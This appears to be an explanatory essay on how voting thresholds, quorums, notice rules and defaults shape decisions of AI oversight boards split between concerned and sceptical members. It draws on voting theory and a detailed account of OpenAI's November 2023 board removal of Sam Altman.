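# Decision rules for AI oversight bodies whose members disagree about AI risk

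## AI oversight bodies and the disagreements inside them

An AI oversight body is a board, trust, committee, commission or standards body with a formal say over how companies develop or release AI. It acts through a decision rule, which turns the members' votes or positions into a decision. The rule covers how many votes a proposal needs, how many members must attend, how much notice they get, and what happens if nothing passes. These details rarely change the outcome when members broadly agree, but they can decide it when some members expect AI to cause a catastrophe and others think the danger is overstated.

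The main kinds of body differ in their powers. A company's board of directors can replace senior executives, and it may give safety questions to a committee. OpenAI's committee, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, had four members and could halt releases it found unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). A trust can choose a company's directors. Anthropic's can elect a majority of a seven-person board, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Advisory ethics boards, such as Microsoft's AETHER Committee, advise company leaders, who may ignore the advice. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write technical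 documents that companies follow by choice or because a law or contract requires it. Public commissions answer to governments. The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI is a borderline case because it assesses evidence but has no power to set rules.

Some of these bodies seek out disagreement. When the OpenAI Foundation added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee in September 2026, it cited his serious view of catastrophic risk and the value of people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Below, "the concerned camp" means members who think catastrophic harm from AI is a serious near-term risk, and "the sceptical camp" means members who think it very unlikely. Survey data give this division some support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating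 AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters are loose, though, since at least a fifth of respondents agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated (43% agreed) and that technical researchers should be concerned about them (77% agreed).

### A committee of seven

Suppose a committee of seven must decide whether a company may release a new AI model. Three members are concerned and put the chance of catastrophic harm from the release at 5%, three are sceptical and put it at 0.01%, and the seventh is somewhere in between. Disagreements in real bodies are more complicated. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that there are many more than two groups, and that people who agree about runaway AI often disagree about open-source models or the power of large companies. But a release vote is yes or no,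 which tends to sort people into two sides whatever their reasons.

Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, each concerned member puts the expected deaths from releasing the model at 50,000 and each sceptic puts them at 100, a 500-fold difference.

Whether that gap affects the vote depends on the benefits. Suppose all seven members agree that the model would save 1,000 lives, perhaps through faster medical research. The release then breaks even at a probability of 0.1%, where expected deaths equal lives saved. Concerned members see a net loss of 49,000 lives and vote no, while sceptics see a net gain of 900 and vote yes. If the model would save only 50 lives, all six of these members would vote no, and if it would save 100,000, all six would vote yes. Members can therefore agree on a vote without sharing an estimate,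 provided their estimates fall on the same side of the break-even point.

### Four disagreements behind one vote

Members of this committee may vote no because they think the danger is high, or because they differ from other members over values, who has the burden of proof, or whom to trust. The vote tally looks the same in each case.

Evidence can settle a disagreement over probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, a person who sees a test result multiplies their odds that the model is dangerous by how many times likelier that result is from a dangerous model than from a safe one. The concerned members' 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and the break-even chance of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. A reassuring result about 53 times likelier from a safe model would therefore bring the concerned members down to the break-even point, and a stronger one would change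 their votes. An alarming result only ten times likelier from a dangerous model would bring the sceptics up to the same point. These tests are demanding but conceivable, and the committee could agree on them before anyone knows the results.

Some evidence suggests that much of the public argument is of this type. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then looked for points where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 25.7% forecasts and 19.0% current facts. Only 11.1% were evaluative, meaning they concerned what is desirable. Koçak and colleagues hold that evidence and critical tests can narrow disputes over forecasts and causes, while disputes over values call for reframing or negotiation.

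That is somewhat encouraging for committees, but podcast guests, unlike committee members, do not have to vote. They also left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unspoken, so the software had to infer them. The classification has no separate category for burden of proof or trust, so it could not have found much of either. Some forecasts resolve only when the event happens, so waiting for them to resolve does not help a committee that must decide before a possible catastrophe.

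Members who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still disagree over values. In *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive told the council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable. Taken literally, that puts the break-even point at zero, so a member who holds this view must vote against release whether the risk is 0.01% or 5%. Another member might vote the same way because they count the loss of future generations. If they treat the catastrophe as equal to a billion deaths, a 0.01% chance means 100,000 expected deaths, a hundred times the benefit. Bristow and colleagues describe a real division of this kind between researchers who weigh the interests of the greatest number, including people not yet born, and others who put first the people the technology already burdens. A better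 test of the model would not settle how much those interests should count.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose the committee's tests are compatible with any risk from 0.01% to 5%. Neither side can then show whether the risk is above or below 0.1%, so the model is withheld if the developer bears the burden of proof and released if the critics do. All seven members could agree on what the tests show and still split four to three over who should bear it. Further testing may narrow the range, and may even end the dispute for this model, but the committee must still decide who bears the burden while the range is wide, and it will face the same question with the next model.

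Differences over the standard of proof can easily go unnoticed. Koçak and colleagues compared podcast arguments by two well-known opponents. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, concludes that gradual development and countermeasures can manage the risks. The researchers trace the disagreement to forecasts and beliefs about causes, and note that both men regard extinction as unacceptable. But a guarantee and a manageable risk are also different standards of proof, so on a committee the two might accept the same facts and still vote against each other.

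How much a member learns from a piece of evidence depends on how far they trust its source. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold, overemphasise or misrepresent information it gives its ethics board, on purpose or not. If a concerned member believes that the company would produce a favourable safety report for a dangerous model one time in ten, such a report can be at most ten times likelier from a safe model. At best, it lowers that member's estimate from 5% to just over 0.5%, which is still five times the break-even point. A second report from the same office adds little if the same bias shaped both. Sceptics can be distrustful too. Bristow and colleagues record the charge that talk of extinction serves AI companies by making their products sound powerful, and a sceptic who believes this will discount a colleague's warning before hearing the reasons for it. New evidence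 about the model cannot resolve this distrust, because it comes through the people who are distrusted, but evidence about those people, such as an outside evaluator's record, sometimes can.

A chair can learn why members disagree by asking each of them what finding would change their vote. Members worried about probabilities can usually name a test, those who object on principle cannot, and those whose complaint is about trust will talk about who runs the test.

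### Deadlock

Deadlock occurs when no option can gather the votes the rule requires, so the default outcome stands even if most members dislike it. The default outcome is whatever happens if the body passes nothing, such as the company releasing the model or holding it back. Suppose the seven-member committee needs four votes to act. Three members insist on full release, three on holding the model back, and the seventh on release to a small group of testers. Nobody will vote for a second choice, so no option passes. Because the seventh member opposes both full release and holding the model back, either default goes against the wishes of four members.

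Deadlock is hard to tell apart from slow deliberation from outside, because members who are still gathering evidence or changing their minds may well reach the necessary votes at a later meeting. UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) reported that diverging attitudes to regulation could make consensus hard for the UN panel, along with a UN official's reply that scientists managed to work together during the Cold War. A panel like that might take months over a paragraph and still agree on it. A better sign of deadlock than delay is that another round, on the same evidence and under the same rule, would end the same way.

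A deliberate refusal to act differs from a deadlock because enough members have voted to refuse. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Kolter testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the safety committee had used its authority to delay releases, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Both were decisions, but a deadlocked committee whose default is to hold would also have kept the models back, and only a record of the motions and votes would show the difference.

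### Sudden takeover

In a sudden takeover, one camp uses a momentary majority to change policy, membership or rules in a way that is hard to reverse once the majority is gone. Such a majority depends on an absence, a vacancy or one member's passing doubt. Vacancies are common enough to make this a practical concern. Kahn reported that Anthropic's trust had two until October 2026.

Ordinary majority rule meets at most one of these conditions. Suppose the seventh member sides with the sceptics and the committee votes four to three to offer the model through the company's own servers. The concerned camp can win the next vote and have the company withdraw the model. But if the same four vote to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, anyone can copy them and no later majority can recall them. If the seventh member sides with the concerned camp instead, that camp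 can also limit later majorities, by passing a rule that every future release needs six votes. Its three members could then block any release for as long as they kept their seats, even after the seventh had changed sides.

Regulatory capture, in which a body set up to oversee an industry comes to serve that industry's interests instead of the public's, is a separate danger. Capture usually works slowly and from outside, through funding, information and appointments, and it can produce unanimous votes. An industry might prefer sceptics about catastrophic risk, who let everything through, or it might equally welcome alarm. Bristow and colleagues report the criticism that fear of extinction invites burdensome rules that large companies can afford and smaller competitors cannot, and draws regulators away from copyright and surveillance. The Council on Foreign Relations questions the UN panel's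 insulation from industry because four of its forty experts hold primary positions at large US technology firms. Four members are far from a majority, so the worry is their influence over the panel's findings, which a stricter voting rule would do little to reduce.

### Why a cure for one failure feeds the other

The obvious protection against a sudden takeover is to require more votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a research note that its author calls rough, describes the trade-off, following the legal scholars Posner and Sykes. As the threshold rises from a simple majority to unanimity, decisions become harder to reach because more members must agree, but the risk of exploitation falls because the majority can override fewer members.

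In a small body, requiring one more vote can replace a risk of takeover by one camp with a risk of deadlock. If a body has n members and needs q votes to pass a proposal, the blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop it, has n − q + 1 members. Consider a seven-member body with two camps of three and one unaligned member. If four votes are required, it takes four members to block, and either camp can act once it wins over the unaligned member. If five are required, neither camp can act without a defector from the other, but any three members can block, so each camp has a veto.

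Other remedies can also solve one problem while creating another. A high attendance requirement stops a few members from deciding while the rest are absent, but it lets a camp block a decision by staying away. Long notice guards against surprise votes but slows the response to an emergency. Meta's Oversight Board handles this with two notice periods. Its bylaws, as quoted by Schuett and colleagues, require eight weeks for in-person meetings and, unless an emergency is imminent, two days for remote ones. A body that lowers its voting threshold to escape deadlock makes its next swing in policy easier. Yet a high threshold does not reliably protect against takeover, because it shields whatever policy is in place when it takes effect, including one that a temporary majority has just passed.

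### The design options on record

Schuett and colleagues give the fullest treatment of how an AI ethics board might decide. They expect virtually all such boards to vote, and they set out the voting rules a board could choose. A board may require more than half the votes, a larger share such as 67%, or unanimity, or it may adopt whichever option gets the most votes. It may calculate the required share from its full membership or only from the members present. If seven members of a ten-person board attend, a majority is six votes under the first method and four under the second.

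A board may let every member vote, or only the members of the relevant subcommittee, and it may give an outside expert a vote on a particular issue. The quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, can be anything from one member to all of them. Schuett and colleagues think the natural figure is the number who could form a majority, and they allow for different quorums for different decisions. Members may vote by paper ballot, show of hands, post or electronic means. The board must also decide whether members may abstain or send a proxy. Schuett and colleagues write that too high a majority or quorum can bias a board towards inaction.

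They do not discuss boards with standing factions or tied votes. Their options work differently when members belong to camps. If the seven-member committee has a quorum of four and decides by a majority of those present, three members from one camp can pass a motion at a meeting of four without persuading anyone else. Requiring a majority of the full membership prevents this, since three votes are no longer enough, but the absence of the seventh member then leaves the committee split three to three, and nothing passes.

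Abstention raises a similar problem. Schuett and colleagues note that members may want to abstain because they are uncertain, and the member between the camps is the most likely to be uncertain. A show of hands also exposes anyone who breaks with their camp, which a secret ballot avoids. Schuett and colleagues also mention quadratic voting, which lets members show how strongly they feel by spending a fixed budget of credits, with each additional vote on the same question taking more credits than the last. In the committee's release decision, concerned members estimate that 49,000 lives are at stake on balance, and sceptics estimate 900. The concerned members would have reason to spend far more of their credits, so the method would give extra weight to the higher estimate of danger whether or not it was the better one.

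## Majority rule and sudden changes of course

Under simple majority rule, whichever of two options gets more votes wins. This is the default rule for boards of companies incorporated in Delaware, including OpenAI, and there is an unusually strong mathematical argument for it. However, it also lets a single member reverse the policy of a closely divided body.

### May's theorem

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies three conditions. Anonymity means that exchanging two members' ballots never changes the result. Neutrality means that if every member reversed their vote, the result would reverse too. Positive responsiveness means that if an option is tied or ahead and one member moves towards it, that option wins. May also assumed that the rule gives a result, even if only a tie, for every combination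 of votes.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose three members of the seven-member committee vote for release, three vote for holding the model back and one abstains. By neutrality, the result must be a tie, because swapping the two options leaves the counts unchanged. If the abstaining member then joins one side, that side wins by positive responsiveness, and further votes for it cannot reverse the result. The same reasoning applies to any tie, so the side with more votes always wins.

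The theorem should persuade an oversight body only to the extent that the body wants all three conditions to hold when one option is irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights. Anonymity is the easiest of the three to defend. A body might want to give its best judges of risk extra weight because mistakes are permanent, and Delaware law permits a company to give some directors more votes than others. But the concerned and sceptical camps disagree about who judges risk best, so almost any weighting would favour one camp's answer.

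Neutrality is harder to defend. Suppose the seventh member puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.08%. On the committee's figures, release would save 1,000 lives and cause 800 expected deaths, so this member would rather release the model than never release it. Suppose also that another month of tests would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. If the benefits arrive evenly over a year, waiting loses 83 lives but lets the committee avoid releasing a dangerous model. The expected gain rises from 200 lives to about 916. Waiting is better because the committee can reverse a decision to hold the model back, but not a decision to publish it.

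This does not by itself justify a biased rule, since the seventh member can make the same calculation and vote to wait. A rule that makes release harder than holding guards against members who don't make the calculation, are mistaken, or miss the vote. But delay can also do irreversible harm, because the 83 deaths cannot be undone. Whoever writes a biased rule has to choose which option it disfavours, and the more dangerous option may differ from one decision to the next.

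Positive responsiveness, the condition that permits sudden reversals, is attractive when each vote reflects a settled judgement, but much less so when the deciding vote reflects a passing doubt.

The theorem also covers only two options. If members' preferences line up on one scale, from holding the model back through limited testing to full release, the middle member's favourite beats each alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. When proposals differ on several dimensions, such as who gets access and after which tests, usually no option beats all the others. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield showed in the 1970s that a chair who controls the order of votes can then, in most cases, move the body from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes.

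### One member between two camps

Suppose the committee meets monthly and its seventh member starts with an estimate of 0.09%, just under the break-even point of 0.1%. In January the committee votes four to three to offer the model through the company's servers. In February a test gives a result that is a third more likely to come from a dangerous model than from a safe one. The seventh member's estimate rises to 0.12%, and the committee votes four to three to withdraw the model. In March another test gives a result that is 1.5 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. The estimate falls to 0.08%, and the company offers the model again.

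Nobody else has changed their vote, because the February result moved the concerned members only from 5% to about 6.6% and the sceptics from 0.01% to 0.013%, leaving both camps far from the break-even point. Customers would find the committee's reversals maddening, but the reversals are defensible because the committee is following the evidence as its most persuadable member reads it.

Sudden changes of course are much harder to defend when one of the options is permanent. Suppose the committee votes each month on whether to publish the weights, and the seventh member has a 20% chance of favouring it at any given meeting. If the months are independent, the chance that the committee refuses twelve times running is 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 7%. It therefore has a 93% chance of publishing within the year, even though the majority is against it at a typical meeting, because the sceptical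 camp has to win only one vote. A member with steadier opinions would reduce the figure, but the permanent option would still have the advantage.

### The discursive dilemma

The result can also depend on which question the chair puts to the vote. Suppose the committee agrees to hold a model back only if the model would be dangerous without safeguards and its safeguards are inadequate. Three members believe both conditions are met. Two think the model is dangerous but trust the safeguards, and two think the safeguards are inadequate but that the model poses little danger.

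| Members | Dangerous without safeguards? | Safeguards inadequate? | Hold the model back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Yes | No | No |
| Two | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 5 to 2 | Yes, 5 to 2 | No, 3 to 4 |

This is the discursive dilemma, also known as the doctrinal paradox. The body holds the model back if the chair takes votes on the two premises and derives the decision from them, but releases it if the chair asks only whether to hold it back. Whoever frames the question therefore decides the result, even though every member votes honestly and consistently in both cases.

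Voting on the premises gives the committee a coherent set of reasons but overrules the four of its seven members who favor release. If the committee votes on the conclusion instead, those four prevail, but the committee releases a model that most members call dangerous, with safeguards that most members call inadequate. Voting on the premises also gives members a reason to vote tactically. If the two members who trust the safeguards both vote that the model is not dangerous, the premise that it is dangerous fails three to four and they get the release they wanted.

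The committee can at least choose its method before anyone knows how members would vote. Even if it decides by voting on the conclusion, separate votes on the premises are worth recording, because the company would learn from them that five members want better safeguards.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The best-known sudden vote in AI oversight took place on OpenAI's nonprofit board after it had shrunk. The board controlled the company and did not answer to its investors. It had nine directors at the start of 2023, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, the last of them in July, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. That left six, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, and lowered the votes needed for a majority from five to four. Three of the six were executives: chief executive Sam Altman, chief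 scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a strategist at a research centre on security and technology.

The board had not filled its vacancies. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued that the directors could not agree on replacements because everyone was counting votes. Gwern's theory was that Altman wanted to use a paper Toner had written as a pretext to expel her, then make his temporary majority permanent by appointing allies. This is commentary, but Sutskever's sworn testimony of October 2025 supports part of it. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he recalls discussing Toner's departure with Altman and supporting it at least at one point. Three executives could not have outvoted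 three outsiders, so Toner would have had to resign or lose another outsider's support. If she had left, the executives would have had a three-to-two majority. By November 2023, however, Sutskever had sided with the outsiders, giving them a four-to-two majority.

On Friday 17 November the four removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. According to Fortune (2023), Brockman wrote that Altman had been invited to a noon video meeting with board members. Fortune also reported that Brockman, who as chair would normally call meetings, did not know about this one. Within minutes the four had removed him from the board as well. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, had little warning.

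The directors' reasons were mainly about honesty and oversight. In their public statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them. Toner gave examples in May 2024, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she described a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, and said it included resistance to board oversight, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). This complaint is serious even if every product was safe, because directors who cannot trust the chief executive's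 reports have little basis for judging the risk of a release.

Some of the evidence was second-hand. At the outsiders' request, Sutskever had sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever testified that he had not checked several of her accounts with the other people involved. Murati has since testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also said Altman had wrongly told her that company lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Her testimony makes the memo more credible but doesn't independently confirm it, since she was its main source. Toner's account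 of what the board did and did not hear is first-hand.

Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Legal60's *Lessons From OpenAI* reports that a law firm reviewed over 30,000 documents for the new board and found that the removal did not arise from concerns about product safety. The firm concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", a weaker conclusion than that the directors were wrong to remove him.

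Sutskever now calls the process rushed and blames the board's inexperience. Yet he also testified to about a year of preparation, which RTÉ describes as gathering evidence and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes as thinking about his concerns. The process could be rushed despite that preparation because only a few directors deliberated, in private. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Altman and Brockman therefore had no chance to answer the case before the vote.

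### What Delaware law requires

The Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section requires, by default, a majority of all directors to attend a meeting and a majority of those present to agree. A video call counts if everyone can hear everyone else. Directors can also act in writing without a meeting, but only if all of them consent, so a single opponent can force a meeting. The statute leaves notice of meetings to each company's bylaws.

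OpenAI adopted its original bylaws in January 2016 and filed them in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). They required that each director get 48 hours' electronic notice of a special meeting's date, place and time, but not its purpose. Directors who attended waived any complaint about notice, unless they came only to object. If the four directors acted at a board meeting under these bylaws, the lack of notice to Brockman was a defect.

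The same bylaws allowed another route by making the directors the corporation's "members", roughly the equivalent of shareholders, with the exclusive right to remove a director. A majority of members could do this by signing a written consent, without a meeting or warning. Delaware Code's *Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2021) permits such consents unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, and Delaware Code (2017) requires prompt notice to the other members only afterwards. Four directors could therefore have removed Altman and Brockman from the board and then, as the whole board, dismissed the chief executive by unanimous consent.

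It is less certain whether that route was open in 2023. The original bylaws capped the board at seven, so OpenAI had presumably amended them by the time it had nine directors. The certificate filed with the original bylaws also stated that the corporation had no members, which would have given a challenger grounds for dispute.

OpenAI's original bylaws also measured a quorum against only the directors then in office, so every departure reduced the attendance needed. Delaware's default rule counts all the seats on a board, including empty ones. A Delaware court has held that the last director on a three-seat board could not act alone, even by written consent.

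A later case suggests that notice has to be honest as well as timely. In *Ghatty v. Mudili* (2025), three directors on a five-member board had voted to remove the other two as company officers. The notice complied with the bylaws, but the agenda omitted the removals and proposed a larger role for one of the two. Vice Chancellor Will held that the removals were voidable, meaning that the two could have them set aside unless the company properly cured the defect. The three argued that notice made no difference because the other two lacked the votes to stop them. Will rejected this, reasoning that fair notice would have let the two prepare a response, consult a lawyer and try to persuade their colleagues. The ruling concerns special meetings, and Delaware's courts do not require notice of particular agenda items at regular ones.

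### How staff and investors reversed the vote

The removal was possible because the voting rule required only a majority, three seats were empty, and one director had changed sides. A two-thirds threshold would not have prevented it, since four of the six directors, exactly two thirds, supported it.

The voting rule does not explain why Altman came back. After 17 November the board had four directors. On 20 November one of them, Sutskever, signed a staff letter demanding that the board resign. He later said he had changed sides because he wanted to save the company from destruction. His change still left a three-to-one majority for keeping Altman out.

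People without votes put pressure on the board. In the letter, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered Altman and his colleagues a new research team. Fortune noted that Microsoft could also withhold the computing power OpenAI needed. Executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and Sutskever recalls Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with its mission. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner also said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her. Within five days of removing Altman, the board agreed to his return, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat.

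Murati, who was interim chief executive for two days, said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). She had pressed the board to bring him back, so she is not a neutral judge, but her claim is plausible because nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave. The directors' secrecy probably made matters worse. They had not prepared staff or investors for the news and gave almost no details afterwards, so Altman's supporters had little to argue against.

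The litigation did not settle who was right. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so it did not have to judge the removal (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI had already changed its rules. Since October 2025, dismissing the chief executive has required the votes of two thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors, according to an expert witness cited in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The three outside directors in 2023 would have met that threshold, since all three voted for the removal.

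### Procedural brakes

An oversight body can keep majority rule and still make it harder for a momentary majority to act. The simplest way is to require advance notice of what members will vote on. This prevents surprise votes and gives the likely losers time to persuade others. But it also gives the person under discussion time to resist, as Sutskever feared Altman would, and that person may control the staff and the records.

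If criminals are using a released model to attack hospitals, however, a 48-hour notice period lets the attacks continue for two more days. A body could let any two members suspend a release immediately, with the suspension lapsing after ten days unless a properly notified meeting renews it. Sceptical members would reasonably want a limit on repeated suspensions, because otherwise two colleagues could keep a model off the market indefinitely.

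A quorum can ensure that both camps attend without labelling anyone as concerned or sceptical. On the seven-member committee, at most four people can attend if one camp stays away, so a quorum of five guarantees at least one member from each. Delaware law allows bylaws to raise the quorum in this way. The drawback is that any three members could block a meeting by boycotting it. In *Ghatty v. Mudili*, the two directors whose jobs were at stake said the day before the meeting that they were too busy to attend, and the other three went ahead. With a quorum of four, the absence of those two would have stopped the board from acting. A common remedy is to let a second meeting, a week later, proceed with fewer members, but a boycott could still delay an emergency decision by that week.

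Requiring a second vote after a delay deals directly with passing doubts. In the example of the committee that votes each month on publishing weights, requiring approval at two consecutive meetings cuts the chance of publication within a year from 93% to about 32%, again assuming that the months are independent. It also delays every good release by a month, which on the committee's figures means 83 lives lost. Urgent withdrawals would need an exemption.

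At OpenAI, requiring a second vote a week later might have prevented the crisis. If staff had reacted to a pending removal as they did to a completed one, Sutskever's change of side would have turned the four-to-two vote into a tie, and the removal would have failed. But Altman would have run the company for that week knowing which directors had voted against him. A delay therefore suits decisions about models better than decisions about the people who supply the board's information.

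Another way to prevent sudden changes is to bar a body from changing its membership and its policy at the same meeting. Otherwise, if a majority vote is enough to expel a colleague, four of the committee's seven members can remove one opponent and hold four of six seats, then remove another and hold four of five. That gives them 80% of the votes, which meets most supermajority requirements, without having persuaded anybody. If expulsions take effect only after the next meeting, the old membership decides policy until then and the remaining members have time to object. Staggered terms also slow a majority that tries to enlarge itself through appointments. In an emergency, the bar may let a member who has leaked secrets or hidden a conflict of interest vote on the response, so the body needs the power to exclude someone from a single decision. That power also needs limits, or a majority could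 use it to exclude its opponents.

A majority of members can avoid all these brakes if they can act by written consent. To prevent this, a Delaware body has to rule out such consents in its certificate of incorporation.

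## What happens when no decision passes

The effect of a voting threshold depends on what happens when a vote falls short of it. Suppose the seven-member committee requires five votes to act. The company holds the model back by default if those votes are needed to release it, but releases it by default if they are needed to stop the release.

| Members who favour release | Release needs five votes | Stopping needs five votes |
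|---|---|---|
| Five or more | Released | Released |
| Three or four | Held back | Released |
| Two or fewer | Held back | Held back |

With three members in each camp, either three or four members will favour release, depending on the seventh. Neither side can reach five votes, so the committee deadlocks and the default outcome applies. If release needs five votes, the three concerned members can keep the model back on their own. If stopping needs five, the three sceptics can get it released on their own. It is therefore pointless to argue about whether five votes is too many before settling the default.

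The default usually depends on the kind of power a body holds. If a committee can halt releases, as OpenAI's can, the default is release, because the company proceeds unless the committee acts. If the company needs the committee's approval, the default is no release. US law contains both arrangements. A company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but it can sell a dietary supplement until the agency shows that the product is unsafe. If a committee's rules don't specify a default, the chair may determine it by choosing how to word the motion, since a motion to approve the release and a motion to delay it can both fail.

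### The case for each default

The main argument for holding back is that, unlike a catastrophe, a delay can be reversed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty built on this default. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they think setting them too high would do far more damage than setting them too low. They add that governments already impose strict controls on risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction, for instance in the nuclear industry.

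Whoever writes the committee's rules can choose a default without deciding which camp is right. If the concerned members' estimate of 5% has a 1.8% chance of being correct, and the sceptics' estimate of 0.01% is correct otherwise, the overall risk reaches the break-even point of 0.1%. Anyone who gives the concerned camp a one-in-fifty chance of being right should therefore prefer to hold back. But this reasoning has the problem that it favours whoever gives the highest estimate. A member who put the risk at 50% would need only a 0.18% chance of being right to bring the overall risk to the same break-even point.

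Sceptics can reply that delay also does irreversible harm, and that a deadlock, unlike a planned month of testing, has no end date. If the deadlock lasts for the whole year in which the model would have saved 1,000 people, all of them die. Some benefits also depend on timing. For example, a model that finds software flaws is most useful to defenders before attackers have a similar one.

Holding back may also achieve little if somebody else releases a similar model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They conclude that a halt must be global, but a sceptic on one company's committee could conclude that the committee's default of holding back protects nobody. They also concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

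These arguments support different defaults for different decisions. Withholding a model's weights is easier to defend as a default because nobody can undo their publication. The case for letting a model continue until enough members object is stronger when it already runs on the company's servers.

### Reversion points and the power to propose

Political economists call the default outcome of a vote the reversion point. The standard model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). In this model, one person, the agenda setter, makes a proposal that the voters must accept or reject as it stands. A voter will accept anything at least as good as the default, so the worse the default is for a voter whose support the setter needs, the more that voter will concede.

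Suppose the committee must decide what share of the company's customers can use a new model, and a proposal needs four votes to pass. The concerned members want 0%, the sceptics want 100% and the seventh member wants 40%. The seventh member cares only about how close the share is to 40%, and votes yes when indifferent. Only the chair can make a proposal, and the committee votes on it once.

If the default is 0%, it is 40 points below the seventh member's ideal of 40%, so they will accept anything up to 80%. A sceptical chair will propose 80%, and it will pass. If the default is 20%, the same chair can get no more than 60%.

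| Default | Result with a sceptical chair | Result with a concerned chair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

A cautious default can therefore lead to a wide release. When the default is to withhold the model entirely, a sceptical chair gets twice the access that the deciding member wants. The chair's opinions affect the outcome unless the default is 40%, the level the seventh member would choose.

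The chair's advantage depends on the ban on amendments. If any member could propose a change, the seventh member would propose 40%, which would win a majority against any alternative. The advantage also depends on who casts the deciding vote. If approval required five votes, a sceptical chair would need the support of a concerned member, who wants 0% and so would lose nothing under a default of 0%. On real oversight bodies, the company often sets the agenda by writing the release plan and submitting it for a yes-or-no vote.

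School budgets in Oregon provide a test of the theory. Before 1987, when voters rejected a district's proposed tax levy, its spending fell to a default level that was often zero or very low. School officials could therefore ask for more than most voters wanted. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let a district that lost the vote spend at least as much as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the default as a threat. The effect may be weaker on a committee, because seven members can negotiate with the setter and thousands of voters cannot.

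### Why members block changes they like

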